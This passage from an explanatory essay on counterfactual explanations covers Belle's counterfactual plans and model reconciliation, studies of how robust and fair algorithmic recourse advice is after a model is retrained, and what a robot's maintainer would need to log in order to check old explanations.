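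Miller, following Halpern and Pearl, requires an explanation to contain something the listener didn't already know. In one of his examples, a planning program takes a preparatory action, and the listener asks why it didn't take the main action straight away. A listener who knows all the rules needs no explanation, because they can work out that a precondition was missing, but one who doesn't know that the main action has this precondition needs to be told.

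Suppose the parcel is late after the refit because the timer closed the door.

| What the listener already believes | What the explanation has to add |
|---|---|
| The new model, but not the timer's setting that day | The timer had closed the door |
| The old model | Cleaning no longer closes the corridor; a timer closed the door |
| The new model and the timer's setting | Nothing |

A listener with the old model may accept "the corridor was closed" as a full explanation. The statement is true, but he will infer that the cleaning closed the corridor, and he may cancel the cleaning. So the explainer should also consider what the listener is likely to do next.

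Sometimes the useful alternative is a whole course of action. In *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans*, Belle (2025) starts from a plan that leads to some outcome and defines a counterfactual explanation as the nearest plan that the agent could carry out and that leads to the opposite outcome. For the robot with the old map, it might be "check the corridor, then take it".

In Belle's example, a robot picks up a glass object, drops it and repairs it, so the object ends up whole. The explanation is the same plan without the repair, after which the object stays broken.

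That depends on what "nearest" means. One of Belle's measures is the difference in the number of actions. By that measure, the plan that picks the object up again instead of repairing it is even nearer, because it has three actions, like the original. Two unrelated plans of equal length would also have a distance of zero. Counting how many actions differ, as Tsirtsis and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

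Two parties may disagree about whether a plan works because their models differ. In model reconciliation, the explanation is a correction to one of the models that removes the disagreement. Belle considers a user who knows the truth and an agent that doesn't, and distinguishes three kinds of correction.

- *A missing action.* The agent drops an object without knowing that it is glass, so it doesn't know that the object broke. Checking the material first would have told it.
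- *A missing fact.* The user tells the agent that the object is glass. The explanation is the smallest addition that is enough for the agent to know the outcome.
- *A false belief.* The agent believes that a metal object isn't metal, so the user has to remove that belief as well as supply the fact.

The robot with the old map needs the last kind of correction, which replaces "closed" with "open". The same idea also applies when a robot corrects a manager.

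Belle assumes, however, that the agent knows the correct rules for how actions change the world, so it can be wrong only about facts. The manager with the old model has a wrong rule, so Miller's framework fits him better because it allows an explanation to contain an equation. Both accounts consist of definitions and worked examples, so neither shows whether people find such corrections helpful.

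### Advice that expires

Researchers have measured how often counterfactuals stop working after a model changes, mostly for classifiers that make decisions about people. They call advice on how to reverse an unfavourable decision "algorithmic recourse". For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that she would get the loan if she earned £55,000 instead of £50,000, and then retrain its classifier before she reapplies.

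Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, survey methods for preventing this. They distinguish four problems: the model changes, several equally good models disagree, people carry out the advice imprecisely, or the original input changes slightly. Of the 35 methods they compare, 18 address model changes. Only two of the 35 account for causal relations between features, and neither of those two addresses model changes.

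In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) compared methods under the same conditions. They trained small neural networks on four datasets and changed each network in eight ways, such as retraining it from a different random start, adding data or altering its architecture. Then they checked which of the original counterfactuals still worked.

With a widely used basic method by Wachter and others, 52% to 68% survived, depending on the dataset. The table compares it with three methods designed to be robust. Distance is the average change per feature, relative to how much that feature typically varies.

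| Method | Breast cancer: survived | Breast cancer: distance | Home credit: survived | Home credit: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter (basic) | 68% | 1.16 | 52% | 0.44 |
| APΔS | 59% | 0.69 | 95% | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE | 97% | 1.86 | 98% | 0.92 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 99.9% | 1.92 | 100% | 0.96 |

The most reliable methods require larger changes, about twice as large as the basic method's on the credit data. But APΔS did better than the basic method on that data with a smaller change, so the size of the change doesn't fully explain how well a method does.

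Whether a counterfactual remains valid after a model changes depends heavily on the kind of change. APΔS is designed to withstand small changes to a network's parameters, and on the breast cancer data 94% of its counterfactuals remained valid after such changes. Only 11% remained valid after retraining from a different random start, although such retraining changed fewer than 5% of the networks' predictions on average across the datasets. A counterfactual that makes the smallest possible change usually lies just across the boundary between two decisions, where a slight shift in that boundary is enough to reverse the decision.

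Robust advice can also be unfair. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, tested three robust methods on 39 datasets. Advice that more often stayed valid tended to direct people towards the typical features of successful cases, which usually reflect the majority group. It also tended to widen the gap between groups in how much effort they needed to follow it.

They propose that the system's owner share the burden by training several equally good models and choosing one that honours the old advice. If one person's advice works in a fraction p of such models, the chance that at least one of k randomly drawn models honours it is

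1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.5 and ten models, the probability that at least one model keeps a given person's advice valid is 99.9%. But the owner has to use one model for everyone. If each of ten people's advice independently has a 50% chance of staying valid under each model, the probability that any of the ten models keeps all ten pieces valid is about 1%. Ganesh and colleagues therefore choose the model that keeps the most advice valid. In their tests, more advice stayed valid this way, though often not all of it.

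### How far this applies to agents

At a single step, an agent's policy is like a classifier: it takes in a situation and returns an action. A counterfactual such as "had the obstacle been 10 cm further left, I would have turned right" may therefore be just as likely as a classifier's to become false after retraining. The rates measured for classifiers don't carry over to agents, because they come from tabular data and single decisions.

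Advice about a task with several steps can be more or less likely to fail than advice about a single decision. If the advice depends on 20 decisions, and each independently has a 98% chance of staying the same after retraining, all 20 stay the same only 67% of the time. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) adds that errors in carrying out the advice accumulate when it consists of a sequence of actions. But an agent that makes one decision differently may recover and still complete the task.

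Agents' surroundings also change. Kostrzewa and Zięba change only the classifier, and they say they don't test causal feasibility or the time needed to follow advice. De Toni and colleagues study a changing world, but their solution needs an estimate of how that world will change. The robot's maintainer would need a similar estimate to promise that a route will still be open next month.

More importantly, this research is about whether advice will work in future. An explanation of a past decision stays true when engineers retrain the system. If £55,000 would have been enough last March, the bank's current classifier doesn't change that. A robust method might give £60,000 instead, which is safer advice but a worse account of how close the applicant came. An agent should therefore give the explanation and the advice separately.

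If engineers have several equally good new policies for an agent, they could run each one in a simulator and choose the one under which the most earlier explanations, such as "if you clear the corridor, I will take it", still hold. Ganesh and colleagues tested this idea only on classifiers.

### What to log

Checking an old explanation means reconstructing the case it was about, including the robot's beliefs at the time. The log would need the following.

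| What to save | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The exact policy, with its software and settings | Finding out what that version of the robot would have done |
| Any random numbers the policy used | Replaying this run instead of a similar one |
| The robot's observations and map, with the time of the last update | Telling "the corridor was closed" from "I believed it closed" |
| Independent records of the schedule, timer and doors | Inferring the background values and checking the robot's beliefs |
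| Every version of the causal model, with the date each equation began to hold and the date the maintainer learned of it | Choosing the right model, and seeing why an earlier explanation was wrong |
| The explanation itself, with the question, the model version and the rule for what counts as the same outcome | Knowing exactly which claim to check |

Before changing anything, the maintainer should replay the run as it was. If the robot takes a different route in the replay, something is missing from the log or the simulator is wrong, and a counterfactual computed from them can't be trusted.

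The maintainer can store an old policy and run it years later, but she can't test the old building after the refit. Before then, she could have cancelled the cleaning on a few days to see whether the corridor opened. The log should therefore also contain the results of any interventions made while the old equations still held.
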